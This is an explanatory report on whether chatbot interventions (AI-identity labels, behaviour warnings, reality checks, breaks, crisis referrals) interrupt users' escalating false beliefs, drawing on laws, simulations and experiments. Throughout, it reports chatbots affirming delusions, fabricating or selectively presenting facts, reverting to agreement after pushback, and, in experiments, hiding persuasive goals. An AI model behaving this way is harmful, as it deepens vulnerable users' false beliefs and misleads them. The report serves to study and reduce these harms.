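# Do in-conversation interventions interrupt escalating harmful beliefs? The evidence on disclaimers, reality checks, breaks and referrals in AI chatbots

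## What the interventions are and what would count as interrupting a belief

A delusional spiral is a run of conversation with an AI chatbot in which the user's confidence in a false belief keeps rising. The user brings an idea, perhaps a scientific breakthrough or a plot against them. The chatbot affirms or encourages it, as CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes, and the user returns with a bolder version, which the chatbot also affirms. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) went through more than a million words of one such exchange, in which ChatGPT spent nearly a month encouraging a user named Allan Brooks in the belief that the world's fate lay in his hands. Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to agree with and validate the user, whatever the truth, sycophancy.

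The term "delusional spiral" describes a conversation and is not a diagnosis. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) uses the similarly neutral term "AI-associated delusions" because the cases differ so much. Some people had earlier psychotic or mood disorders, used stimulants, were isolated or had lost sleep, while others had no psychiatric history.

Nobody has a good count of how many people develop harmful beliefs while using chatbots. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. OpenAI's chief executive put weekly users at 800 million that same month, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT's replies. Together, these figures imply about 560,000 people a week. That total includes people whose illness has nothing to do with a chatbot,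 and it omits people who come to believe something false and dangerous without showing signs of psychosis or mania.

Companies and legislators have responded with disclaimers, reality-check prompts, session breaks and referral nudges. Any of these might change what a user believes, or it might change only what the user thinks of the chatbot or only what the chatbot writes.

### The four families

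Disclaimers are notices about the chatbot. The simplest is the AI-identity label, which states only that the user is talking to an AI. European Union guidelines of July 2026 offer the model wording "You are interacting with an AI system", which is reproduced in *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. A behaviour warning describes what the chatbot may do, such as agree with users who are wrong or present facts selectively. An intent disclosure describes what the operator has told the chatbot to achieve in this conversation. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested an intent disclosure that quoted the chatbot's actual instructions, including the order to hide its persuasive goal.

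In a reality-check prompt, the chatbot questions the belief itself, offers contrary evidence or asks the user to test it. (Gambling sites use "reality check" for a pop-up showing time and money spent, which this report calls an activity pop-up.) OpenAI published a sample reply to a user who, after many earlier messages, writes that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. The reply acknowledges the fear, then contradicts the belief: "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." It offers another explanation, that anxious or overwhelmed people can feel targeted when they are not. It then gives breathing and grounding exercises, suggests talking to a professional, a friend or a doctor, and ends by inviting the user to keep talking.

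Only the contradiction and the alternative explanation are a reality check. The rest is comfort and referral, and the closing invitation works against taking a break. If a user calmed down after such a reply, nobody could tell which part had helped.

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, contains the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. When users seem to be losing touch with reality without knowing it, Claude should avoid reinforcing the beliefs, may "validate the person's emotions without validating false beliefs", should share its concerns openly, and can suggest a professional or a trusted person. Reasonable disagreement does not count as detachment from reality. These instructions require less than OpenAI's sample reply contains, because a chatbot can stop reinforcing a belief and voice concern without giving evidence against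 it. They also discourage Claude from revisiting its own earlier behaviour in the conversation, so a user whose belief rests on something Claude endorsed may never see an explicit retraction.

Anthropic also describes a "long conversation reminder", which it attaches to the user's message to help Claude keep following its instructions as a conversation gets longer. The reminder is addressed to Claude, so it can affect the user only through Claude's replies.

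A session break is a suggested or enforced pause in use. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) introduced ChatGPT's version, a pop-up during long sessions that reads "You’ve been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" The user can press "Keep chatting" or "This was helpful", and one click dismisses the pop-up. Neither the question nor the buttons refer to anything the user has been discussing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (May 2026) still included break suggestions among ChatGPT's safeguards.

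Referral nudges prompt the user to contact a crisis line, a clinician or someone they trust. ChatGPT shows a message headed "Help is available" with details of 988, the US crisis line. With Trusted Contact, a newer feature, an adult user names one other adult in the settings, and that person has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that it may alert the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short notice that includes none of the chat.

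Trusted Contact works only if the user has enrolled beforehand. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reported that the setup may be difficult for someone already in crisis. The feature also responds only to self-harm. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety notes that carry warning signs from one ChatGPT conversation to the next, but these cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. A user who is in high spirits and certain they have a mission to save the world would trigger neither feature.

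### What the law requires

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to companion chatbots, which are systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. The operator must give notice that the chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), a law firm's briefing, notes that the statute does not explain how to apply that test. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that they are dealing with an AI and, at least every three hours of continuing use, remind them to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. An adult who knows that the companion is software may therefore receive no notice and no break reminder. For users of any age, the operator must have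 a protocol on suicide and self-harm that includes referral to a crisis service.

New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires the operator of an AI companion to notify every user that they are "not communicating with a human", at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours while it continues. New York does not require break reminders. The notice duty took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal or self-harming talk and refer the user to crisis services. The state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. The enacted notice section does not require a statement that the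 companion is "unable to feel human emotion", although some accounts of the law, including Higley's *Ask the expert* (2026), say it does. Those words come from a separate bill on the New York State Senate's site.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* calls for a narrow reading of that exception. Some providers were given until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marking to AI-generated content, but this extension did not cover the chatbot notice. The guidelines also recommend repeating the notice during use, especially for vulnerable people who may lose track of what they are talking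 to, though AKOS does not present this as a duty.

None of these provisions requires a company to question a user's false belief. New York's notice is based on a theory about attachment. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, told Gothamist (*NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*) that people know they are talking to an AI but still start treating it as human, and that a reminder interrupts this process. He may be right about attachment, but that leaves open how the reminder affects a user's certainty about a plot or a discovery.

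### The chain from notice to lasting change

For an intervention to end a spiral by changing the user's mind, seven things have to happen:

1. The message appears in front of a user who needs it.
2. The user notices it.
3. The user understands it.
4. The user's view of the chatbot changes.
5. The user becomes less confident of the false belief.
6. The user acts differently, for example by dropping a dangerous plan or calling a doctor.
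7. The change lasts, including after the user goes back to the chatbot.

The chain can fail at any step. When a message depends on detection, it can fail at the first step, because spirals are rare. At OpenAI's figure of 7 users in 10,000, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag about 6 users who need help and 100 who do not. A stricter detector would wrongly flag fewer people but miss more of the 7.

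People can notice a message without being affected by it. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 97.8% of the people who saw an AI-identity label remembered it, but the chatbot shifted their opinions about as much as those of people who saw no label. In a spiral, the AI itself often becomes the object of the delusion, as *“AI Psychosis” in Context* observes. A user who believes that a conscious being has awakened inside the software can read "You are interacting with an AI system" without seeing any contradiction.

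Trusting the chatbot less may not weaken the user's belief. By the time a warning appears, the user may have notes, calculations and signs from daily life that seem to support the belief independently of the chatbot. Distrust can also extend to accurate statements, since a user who discounts everything the chatbot writes will discount its reality checks too. Misinformation researchers therefore measure discernment, the gap between belief in true claims and belief in false ones, separately from general distrust.

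Someone can doubt a belief and still act on it, for example by sending a threatening letter, or remain convinced and still agree to see a doctor because a sister asked. A referral nudge may work in the second way, and a session break may simply stop the chatbot from agreeing with the user for a night, so neither has to pass through every link in the chain to do some good. A user who sleeps, sees a doctor and stays certain is safer, but the belief has not been interrupted.

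An intervention interrupts a belief if users who receive it end up less confident in the false belief than similar users who do not, and the difference remains after they return to the chatbot. The intervention has worked even if their confidence only levels off while the other group's climbs. The comparison group is essential because some people come out of a spiral without any intervention.

### How to read the results

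Many experiments report a standardised effect, written d or g, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Suppose 200 users see a warning, 200 do not, and all of them then rate their confidence in a false belief from 0 to 100. If the warned users average 65, the others average 70, and the standard deviation is 25, then d is 5 divided by 25, or 0.2. A different 400 people would have given a somewhat different gap, and a 95% confidence interval accounts for this. If the trial were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference. Here the interval runs from 0.1 to 9.9 points, so the warning probably lowered confidence in the belief, but the effect could be trivial or quite useful.

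Now suppose the gap had been 1 point. The interval would include zero, but that would not prove the warning useless, because a small trial can easily miss a real effect. In an equivalence test, researchers choose in advance the smallest difference that would matter, say 5 points either way, and check whether the data rule out anything bigger. They usually do this with two one-sided tests, which is equivalent to checking that a 90% interval lies inside those bounds. With 200 users in each group, the interval is −3.1 to 5.1, which extends past 5, so the test fails. With 400 in each, it is −1.9 to 3.9, and researchers can conclude that any effect is smaller than 5 points.

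### Which evidence can measure which link

Much of what companies publish is about the chatbot's replies. OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 met the company's standards in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, compared with 27% for the previous version. This measures whether the chatbot writes the right message, which is only the first step in an intervention, and the clinicians who judged the replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* also scores replies, using 14 scripted scenarios of 20 turns each. Researchers have to ask or observe people to learn what happens to the user.

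| Kind of evidence | Links it can measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal models of belief change | None directly; a model shows which links could matter if its assumptions hold | Whether people reason as the model assumes |
| Randomised experiments with chatbot users | Noticing, understanding, view of the chatbot and belief; lasting change if researchers follow up | Whether people deep in a spiral respond as volunteers do |
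| Tests on simulated users (a language model or script plays the user) | Whether the chatbot produces the message | Everything that happens in a person |
| Chat logs and case reports | Whether the message appeared, what the user wrote next, sometimes action and lasting change | What would have happened without the intervention |
| Gambling and social media trials | Noticing and action, sometimes lasting change | Confidence in a specific false belief |
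| Misinformation research | Belief and discernment, sometimes lasting change | Whether results for single claims carry over to a belief built up over weeks |
| Studies of referral | Action, such as calling a crisis line or seeing a clinician | Whether the belief changed |

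## How beliefs escalate in conversation: formal models and experiments

An agreeable chatbot can lead even a perfectly logical user into a false belief. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this by simulating conversations between a sycophantic bot and an ideal Bayesian, a user who follows the rules of probability exactly. She starts with some degree of belief and revises it after each piece of evidence, according to how much more likely that evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false. Chandra and colleagues treat her as a best case because if she is vulnerable, ordinary people probably are too.

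### One round of the simulated conversation

The user is trying to settle a question with two possible answers, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulations "safe" is the true answer. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states a view. She chooses it in proportion to her current belief, so if she is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous, she will say so 70% of the time.
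2. The bot privately draws two facts that bear on the question. Each fact points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The bot picks a reply. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it reports whatever best supports the view the user has just stated, and invents the fact if it has to. Otherwise it picks one of its two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
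4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

Beliefs escalate because each of the bot's replies depends on the view the user has just stated, and the user's next statement depends on that reply. The bot is not designed to convince the user of anything, and it supports true views as readily as false ones.

The user starts with 50% confidence in the false answer. A conversation lasts 100 rounds and counts as a catastrophic spiral if her confidence reaches 99% at any point. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They estimate from earlier measurements that π for leading chatbots is between 0.5 and 0.7.

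The first simulated user was naive and assumed that the bot was impartial. With π at zero, catastrophic spirals almost never happened. The rate was significantly higher at a π of 0.1 and reached half of all conversations at a π of 1, where no real fact reaches the user and the outcome depends on which opinion she happened to voice first. A bot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's view, also caused spirals, so fabrication is harmful even without sycophancy. Sycophancy made it worse, since the sycophantic bot caused more spirals at every π above zero.

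Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. They first made the bot truthful, so that it could choose which facts to report but could not invent any. Spirals became rarer, but the rate still rose with π and was above the baseline at a π of 0.1. A truthful bot can still support a false belief by leaving out the facts that count against it.

The other remedy was to inform the user. The informed user knows how the bot works except for the value of π, which she infers from the conversation, starting with every value equally likely. Her rate of catastrophic spirals was much lower than the naive user's at every π. It still exceeded the baseline for values from 0.1 to 0.5, but declined from 0.6 upwards because a bot that agrees nearly all the time is easy for her to detect.

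Combining the remedies did not eliminate spirals either. Informed users talking to the truthful bot spiralled less often than naive users, but more often than the baseline once π reached 0.2. They also spiralled more often than informed users talking to the fabricating bot. Chandra and colleagues suspect that users are slower to detect selective truth because it leaves fainter statistical traces than fabrication.

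### A worked example

The arithmetic is easiest with confidence written as odds, so 50% is 1 to 1 and 99% is 99 to 1. Each reply multiplies the odds that the false view is right by the probability of that reply if the view were right, divided by its probability if the view is wrong.

Suppose a naive user starts at 50% and voices the false view in every round. She thinks a confirming reply has a probability of 3/5 if her view is right and 2/5 if it is wrong, so each confirmation multiplies her odds by 1.5. After 11 confirmations in a row her odds are 86 to 1, just short of the threshold, and the twelfth raises them to 130 to 1, or 99.2%.

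Suppose instead that the user knows π is 0.5. (This is a simplification, because Chandra and colleagues' informed user has to learn π.) She expects the fabricating bot to confirm her view automatically half the time and to report an honest fact the other half. The probability of a confirmation is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if her view is right and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 if it is wrong. Each confirmation therefore multiplies her odds by 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, and she needs 35 in a row to pass 99% confidence.

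A contradicting reply shifts her belief more than a confirming one. The bot contradicts her only when it replies honestly, which it does half the time, so the probability of a contradiction is 0.2 if her view is right and 0.3 if it is wrong. A contradiction therefore multiplies the odds she gives her view by 2/3, which cancels about three confirmations.

With π at 0.5, a user who keeps voicing the false view gets about seven confirmations and three contradictions in every ten rounds. The naive user treats these as four net confirmations and passes 99% confidence in the false view after about 30 rounds. For the user who knows π, the same ten replies reduce the odds of the false view by about a quarter. She therefore tends to drift towards the truth, and spirals only after an unlucky run of replies.

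Probability theory also limits how often such bad luck can occur. A reasoner who starts at even odds and has a correct model of the bot will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most 1 conversation in 99. For Chandra and colleagues' informed user, this limit applies to the average over all the values of π she thought possible. Her risk is therefore around 1% or less on average, whereas a naive user's can reach 50%. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a small risk matters when hundreds of millions of people use a product.

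The same arithmetic suggests another reason the truthful bot is more dangerous to informed users. It can confirm a false view only when one of its two facts supports that view, so its confirmations still carry information. A user who knows that π is 0.5 should multiply her odds by 0.72/0.52, or about 1.38, for each confirmation. Fifteen in a row are enough to make her more than 99% confident in the false view.

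### What the example implies for each intervention

After her twelfth confirmation, the naive user is at odds of 130 to 1. The table shows what an ideal reasoner in her position would believe after each kind of intervention.

| What happens | Odds on the false belief | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-identity label appears | 130 to 1 | 99.2% |
| She takes a session break and learns nothing new | 130 to 1 | 99.2% |
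| A behaviour warning tells her that π is 0.5, and she discounts only later replies | 130 to 1 | 99.2% |
| She gets the same warning and reweighs all 12 earlier replies | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| The bot contradicts her once | 86 to 1 | 98.9% |
| A friend who is right nine times in ten disagrees with her | 14 to 1 | 93.5% |

The label has no effect because it gives her no information about π. A warning does, but it only changes how strongly the bot's replies count as evidence. If she applies it only to later replies, her certainty rises more slowly but doesn't fall. To become less certain, she has to discount the replies she has already accepted, and few warnings include that instruction. Even then her confidence only falls to 83%, because a warning supplies no evidence that the belief is false.

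A pause adds no evidence either. It prevents further confirmations while it lasts, which helps someone who is 70% sure of the belief but does little for someone who is 99% sure. A contradiction does add evidence, but one contradicting reply from the bot has little weight against twelve confirming ones. The friend's disagreement counts for more because the friend is more reliable and does not adjust the answer to suit her.

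The effect of the contradiction in the table also depends on her believing that it reflects the facts. Suppose she knows that a company programmed its chatbot to dispute every claim of a certain type, true or false. The reply is equally likely whether she is right or wrong, so an ideal reasoner would ignore it. A reality-check prompt would have to offer something she can verify, such as a calculation she can repeat or an expert she can ask.

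Timing also matters, because the user voices each view in proportion to her belief in it. At 60% confidence in the false view, she voices the true one in four rounds out of ten, and the sycophantic bot then supports the truth. At 99%, she almost never voices the true view. A contradiction that lowers her confidence from 60% to 50% therefore makes the bot more likely to support the truth in the next round, whereas the same contradiction at 99% is followed by more agreement with the false view.

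### Do people respond this way?

The model's central mechanism is that people treat selected evidence as a fair sample. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, proved a similar result for a chatbot that draws its examples from the user's stated hypothesis. The user grows more confident in that hypothesis without getting closer to the truth. They then tested 557 people on a puzzle in which players must discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". Over three rounds, each player stated a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and received another sequence from an AI.

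When the sequences came from a fixed random list of even numbers, 29.5% of players found the rule, compared with 5.9% when an ordinary GPT-5.1 chose the sequences. Players' confidence rose by 5.4 points with ordinary GPT and fell by 56.8 points with the random list. The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as one instructed to confirm every guess. Like the truthful but selective bot, it could mislead people using valid examples.

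A chatbot that picked sequences to disprove the player's guess lowered players' confidence by 20.6 points, but only 14.1% of them found the rule, not significantly more than the 8.4% who found it with the confirming chatbot. Contrary evidence can therefore weaken a false belief without reliably leading people to the right answer. Players had held their guesses for only a few minutes and nothing depended on them, so we can infer little from the size of the drop about how contrary evidence would affect someone who has spent a month on a theory.

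Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied beliefs that mattered more to the people holding them. The 11 AI models they tested affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those who got the affirming chatbot rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more.

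In another experiment relevant to AI-identity labels, participants read identical advice but were told that it came from either an AI or a person. They trusted the advice less when it was attributed to an AI, but sycophantic advice affected their judgement of who was in the right just as much, whichever source they were told.

Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot, partly because participants often read neutral replies as approval. Their results therefore show the difference between the effects of affirmation and disapproval, and some of that difference may come from disapproval making people less sure of themselves.

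*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) included a neutral comparison. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o, which validated their view of gun control, challenged it, discussed it without special instructions or talked about cats and dogs instead (described in Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*). Two further experiments added other political topics and models, bringing the total to 3,285 participants. Sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. Participants considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, which is a problem for any reality check that opens with disagreement.

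Rathje and colleagues also separated the effects of facts and validation by having some chatbots present facts and others simply agree or disagree. One-sided facts accounted for the effect on extremity and certainty, while validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that a warm, human-like tone made no difference to how far sycophantic advice shifted people's judgement. Making a chatbot less gushing may therefore change how users feel about it without changing what they come to believe.

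### Evidence that ordinary chatbots moderate people's choices

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached a more reassuring result. They gave about 1,500 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as forecasting the stock market, working out a tax bill or deciding how much money to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then made their decision either straight away or after chatting for up to four minutes with a chatbot set up to behave like ChatGPT or with a more sycophantic version.

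The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. It still moved people away from that leaning. The gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than in the group that had no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82.3% had predicted that the gap would widen.

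In the more sycophantic version, 77% of the considerations supported the participant's leaning, and the moderating effect disappeared, leaving choices about where they would have been without any chat. Sycophancy therefore pushed people towards their initial view, but even the more sycophantic version only cancelled out the benefit of the information. The share of supporting arguments predicted the effect on choices better than flattery did, in line with what Rathje and colleagues found.

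These results fit the arithmetic of the worked example. If 38% of what a chatbot raises counts against the user's view, an attentive user sees a good deal of contrary evidence, some of it new to her. Conlon and Schwardmann report that Rathje and colleagues' unprompted chatbots also left political attitudes unchanged. By contrast, the puzzle players in Batista and Griffiths' experiment had no evidence except the sequences the AI selected for them. The danger seems to lie in conversations, such as spirals, where the user sees almost no contrary evidence.

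There are good reasons not to extend this reassuring result to spirals. Participants had formed their leanings only minutes earlier, and the average chat lasted three minutes. Most of the outcomes were choices, and the results for certainty were different. People who had talked to the ordinary chatbot were 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations more certain that they had chosen well, and the more sycophantic version raised certainty further. Added certainty is harmless when the choice has improved, but it can start a spiral in someone who is already wrong. However, the ordinary chatbot did not detectably increase people's confidence that the right choice lay on the side they had first favoured, which is the measure closest to confidence in an existing belief.

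### What an ideal reasoner leaves out

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the user's tiredness, loneliness, illness and feelings about the chatbot, all of which Chandra and colleagues' simulations leave out. The title refers to a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. In the paper's account, the user voices a fear, and the chatbot validates it fluently, confidently and sympathetically. The user's belief and their attachment to the chatbot both grow stronger. The strengthened belief then enters the conversation history, which shapes the chatbot's next reply.

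To illustrate the loop, the researchers had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play users with different levels of paranoia and another play the chatbot, in 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. Because a language model played the user, this is evidence only about how the chatbot responds to a user's paranoia.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for a feedback loop between users and chatbots in real conversations. They used a language model to mark each message that endorsed a delusion, in a set of more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who had shown delusional thinking while using chatbots. A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the data much better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. Users had a strong effect on the chatbot's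 next message, but this effect faded within about a turn. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker and lasted somewhat longer.

The largest accumulated influence, however, was the effect of the chatbot's own earlier messages on its later ones. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so. The simulated bot in Chandra and colleagues' model has no memory, so it lacks this source of persistence. If the pattern is general, a user who takes a break and reopens the same conversation returns to a chatbot that is still likely to endorse the delusion. The effect of a single contradiction may not last either. In small tests with simulated users, *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) found that chatbots prompted to push back were affirming the delusion again within a few turns. Mehta and colleagues caution that their method establishes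 only which messages help to predict later ones. Something outside the chat, such as a week of poor sleep, could affect both the user's messages and the chatbot's.

Illness can change how much weight a person gives to evidence. Dohnány and colleagues note that people with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on very little evidence, a pattern called jumping to conclusions. If a user treats each confirming reply as making the belief three times as likely, instead of one and a half times, five replies take them past 99%. Mehta and colleagues point out that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective, though this calculation might suggest that a contradiction would work just as quickly as a confirmation. The Bayesian model cannot represent a person who accepts confirmations but dismisses objections.

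Dohnány and colleagues also argue that people who are emotionally attached to a chatbot find it harder to tell when a reply deserves suspicion, although they acknowledge that the direct evidence is thin. In one study they cite, seeing a chatbot as intelligent predicted changes of belief better than seeing it as conscious. That counts somewhat against notices designed to stop people treating the software as a person. Attachment could also cut users off from other people, the most useful source of contrary evidence. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report from five studies, one lasting three weeks, that sycophantic AI changes how people approach their closest relationships.

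Then there is the question of whether a belief fades when nobody is feeding it. An ideal Bayesian's confidence stays where it is until new evidence arrives, which is why the session break has no effect in the table. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, assumed instead that beliefs drift back to a resting level. Let H be the logarithm of the odds on the delusional view, so that zero means undecided. In the simplest case, where the user has no initial bias, H changes at the rate

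aH − 2r sinh(H)

Here a is the strength of the feedback, the product of how much the chatbot echoes the user and how much the user likes flattery. The function sinh grows steeply as H moves away from zero, and r sets the pull back towards doubt. Any belief fades if a is less than 2r, but settles at a high level of confidence if a is greater than 2r. With r at 0.5 and a at 2, for example, it settles at about 90%. Strong enough outside evidence can then return the user to the objective view, while weaker evidence only lowers their confidence a little.

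During a break, a drops to zero and the belief begins to fade by itself. In this model, a long enough break works even if the user learns nothing new, which contradicts the Bayesian result. Ghosh and colleagues chose their values for illustration and did not estimate them from people, so the model cannot be used to predict how long such a break would have to be. Neither model accounts for lost sleep, and a night's rest might restore some of a person's judgement without giving them any new information. By contrast, coming to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them did not stop Allan Brooks and another user, Eugene Torres, from continuing to spiral.

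## Experiments with labels and warnings shown to chatbot users

In the simulations, users who knew how the sycophantic bot worked spiralled less often than those who did not. In 2026, three research teams ran randomised trials with 7,318 participants in total to test whether giving real people information about a chatbot also protects them. AI-identity labels had no detectable effect. Warnings and intent disclosures roughly halved the influence of chatbots that argued for a political position. But when the chatbot took the user's side in a personal conflict, a warning reduced people's trust in it and did not reliably change what they concluded about themselves.

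### AI-identity labels

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) recruited people who had been in an ambiguous dispute, for example over excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business. Each participant discussed the dispute for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that had been instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". The four groups differed only in the banner above the chat. The first group had no banner, and the second had an AI-identity label, "This chatbot is AI, not human." The third had a behaviour warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the fourth had the same warning with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

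After the chat, the 2,610 participants rated the chatbot. They also rated whether they had been in the right, on a scale from 1 to 7, and whether they should apologise, make things better or change something about themselves. The AI-identity label made no detectable difference to any of these ratings. Ratings of the chatbot were within 0.08 standard deviations of those in the group without a banner, and the effects on participants' ratings of being in the right and of repairing the conflict were 0.05 or smaller.

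Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a more prominent label and measured the chatbot's influence directly. Each of their 1,500 British participants rated one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, talked for two to six rounds with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated the policy again. The researchers chose policies on which an earlier study had found people fairly easy to persuade, and presented the chat as outreach from a campaign. People in the label group first saw a card with the EU's official "AI generated" badge, which they had to keep open for at least ten seconds. Banners above and below the messages repeated the notice throughout the chat.

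Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without the label and by 13.1 points with it. After adjustment for people's starting positions, the difference was 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08. That interval falls within the equivalence bounds of 3.7 points in either direction (d = 0.15) that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set before collecting the data, so the result is evidence that any effect of the label was small.

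The likely reason is that the label told people almost nothing new. In the group that saw no label, 98% said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% misremembered seeing one. A label could be more informative to someone who mistakes a chatbot for a person, but a user in a delusional spiral has usually opened the chatbot app themselves, so they probably already know it is an AI.

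### Disclosing what the chatbot is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's remaining participants saw the same badge and an intent disclosure. The card warned them that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. It named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted the instructions, and listed the kinds of evidence the chatbot would use. During the chat, the banner repeated that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion". The chatbot behaved the same way in every group because its server never received information about which notice a participant had seen.

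Support rose by only 6.3 points in this group. Compared with the label alone, the disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.8 points (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3; d = 0.25). Estimated persuasion was lower with the disclosure on all 60 policies. About a fifth of the group could not correctly recall the disclosure afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that it reduced persuasion by about 8.6 points among the people who took it in.

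They explain the result with persuasion knowledge, a concept the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright set out in 1994. People learn from experience how others try to influence them, and they can use that knowledge to resist when they recognise an attempt. A notice should therefore help if it reveals a motive that people had not already worked out. The AI-identity label revealed no such motive, but the intent disclosure did, and people who saw it scored 0.71 points higher on a seven-point measure of how much they had noticed the chatbot trying to persuade them.

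Other results fit this account. People who saw the disclosure reported arguing against the chatbot in their heads more often. In the chat, 15.5% of them used an explicit phrase of disagreement such as "not convinced", compared with 7.5% of people who saw only the label. The disclosure group were no angrier, and they did not leave early. But the researchers asked about recognition, counterarguing and anger only after people had rated the policy again, so they cannot show that recognising the attempt caused the resistance. Some participants may also have reported a smaller change because they did not want to look easily manipulated.

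The intent disclosure combined a named position, quoted instructions and the revelation that the chatbot was hiding its goal, and the trial cannot separate their effects. If the revelation produced most of the effect, disclosure would work less well for a company whose chatbot has no hidden goal.

This matters for delusional spirals because in most cases nobody has instructed the chatbot to convince the user of anything, and it agrees because training has made it agreeable. Showing users its real instructions might even reassure them, since Anthropic, for example, instructs Claude to avoid reinforcing beliefs that are out of touch with reality. Behaviour warnings are the more relevant test because a company can honestly tell users how its chatbot tends to behave.

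### Warnings about how chatbots behave

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a general, few-sentence warning. It explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. American participants read it before talking with a chatbot instructed to change their view. The control group read no warning.

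In the first study, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome was an average of four attitude questions and a choice between two charities for a $100 donation. The warning reduced persuasion by 1.81 points on a 100-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.89.

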